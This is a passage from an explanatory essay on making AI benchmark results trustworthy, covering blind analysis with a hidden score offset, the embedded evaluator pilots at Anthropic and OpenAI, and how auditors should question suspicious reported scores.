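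The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab is a good example because its result matched an earlier one. The team measured how fast the magnetic axis of a particle called the muon turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret, so nobody on the team could convert the measurements into a final value. In February 2021, the members voted to open the envelope containing the rate, and the value agreed with the one from Brookhaven National Laboratory within the margin of error. Einstein and de Haas could have stopped correcting when they got the number they expected, but the Fermilab team couldn't do this because it couldn't see its result before the vote.

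An evaluation team could use the same hidden-constant method. Someone outside the team picks a secret whole number between −50 and 50, and the software adds it to the number of correct answers on a 500-item benchmark. If the software displays 371, the true count could be anywhere from 321 to 421, so the team can't tell whether the model has reached 80 percent.

This hides the score but not whether each correction raises or lowers it. If accepting answers with units raises the displayed count by seven, the team knows that the real count also rose by seven, and a team that wants a high score can keep the corrections that help. The software should therefore report only that seven verdicts changed, so that the team has to decide whether answers with units are correct without knowing which choice benefits the model.

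Someone still has to read the answers and will see some of the failures. This is tolerable if the software picks the items at random. With a sample of 40 and a score of 80 percent, the standard error is about 6 points, which is far too imprecise for anyone to steer the score toward a forecast. When people grade answers by hand, the software can mix the new model's answers with an older model's and hide the names, although graders may recognise a model's style.

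When the corrections are finished, the team freezes the setup, records the date, removes the constant and publishes the score. If the team later finds a mistake, it can correct it openly by publishing both the original and corrected scores.

Blind analysis does not stop a developer from choosing the best of many finished models, or remove a fault that nobody notices. Readers also can't tell whether somebody looked at the result early, which takes one command in most test software, so someone with nothing to gain from the result should hold the secret number.

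### Who can ask for the evidence

AI companies hold the logs, run counts and unpublished scores, and until recently outsiders could only request them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

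The first results show how much that right matters. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's conclusions on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument has gaps, but they can't check the argument itself.

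*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the confidential version that METR read, the central estimate was just below 2, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but a reader could not have known how close that estimate was to 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

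An earlier review by METR staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much less evidence to work with. The reviewers used only the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a point of methodology, but kept all their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Just as an outside reader can agree with a company's conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, an auditor may conclude that a score is about right and that the report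 gives no good reason to believe it.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most useful terms for an auditor, because they include many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, which are close to the item-level records described above. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks and takes no payment. It can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request the removal of other confidential information, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

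Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned that their team had discarded four runs, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo could, however, report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

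Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

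These arrangements cover misaligned behaviour, monitoring and the pace of research. None of them gives an outsider the job of checking whether an ordinary benchmark score came from the first run or the tenth. The companies also agreed to them voluntarily, so the evaluators can't really demand anything. Their best means of pressure is the right to tell the public what they asked for and did not get.

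### Questions before accusations

An auditor who finds an impossible average or a series that fits too well should first write to the people who reported it. The auditor should include the calculation and ask specific questions, since a general request to explain the result is likely to get a general answer. These questions should cover how many runs went into the score, how many items the team graded, how it rounded, when it wrote the forecast, and whether it has the logs.

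Suspicious figures often have mundane explanations, such as the wrong participant numbers that Brown and Heathers found or the programming error behind the Chinchilla intervals. In the Chinchilla case, an accusation of fraud would have been wrong and would have made a frank reply less likely.

The auditor can test an explanation as well as a score. If a developer replies that 80.0 percent on 198 questions was an average of three runs, the log should show three complete runs dated before publication, with a total of 475 correct answers out of 594. An explanation with details that can be checked is more credible than one that would fit any number. A refusal to share logs is weaker evidence than it seems, since the logs may contain private test questions or trade secrets, and the developer may be willing to show them to a third party.

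Auditors can fool themselves in the same ways as developers. An auditor who checks only the reports of a company they dislike, or who runs a dozen tests and mentions only the one that failed, is reporting selectively. It helps to choose the reports and tests beforehand and to publish passes as well as failures. It also helps to disclose any interest in the outcome, as the Cohere researchers did when they criticised Chatbot Arena.

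If the developer does not reply within a reasonable time, the auditor can publish that the score does not fit the setup as described, along with the date they asked about it and the fact that they received no reply. Calling the score "fabricated" is a claim about what somebody did and intended, and it needs evidence such as altered records or runs that never took place.
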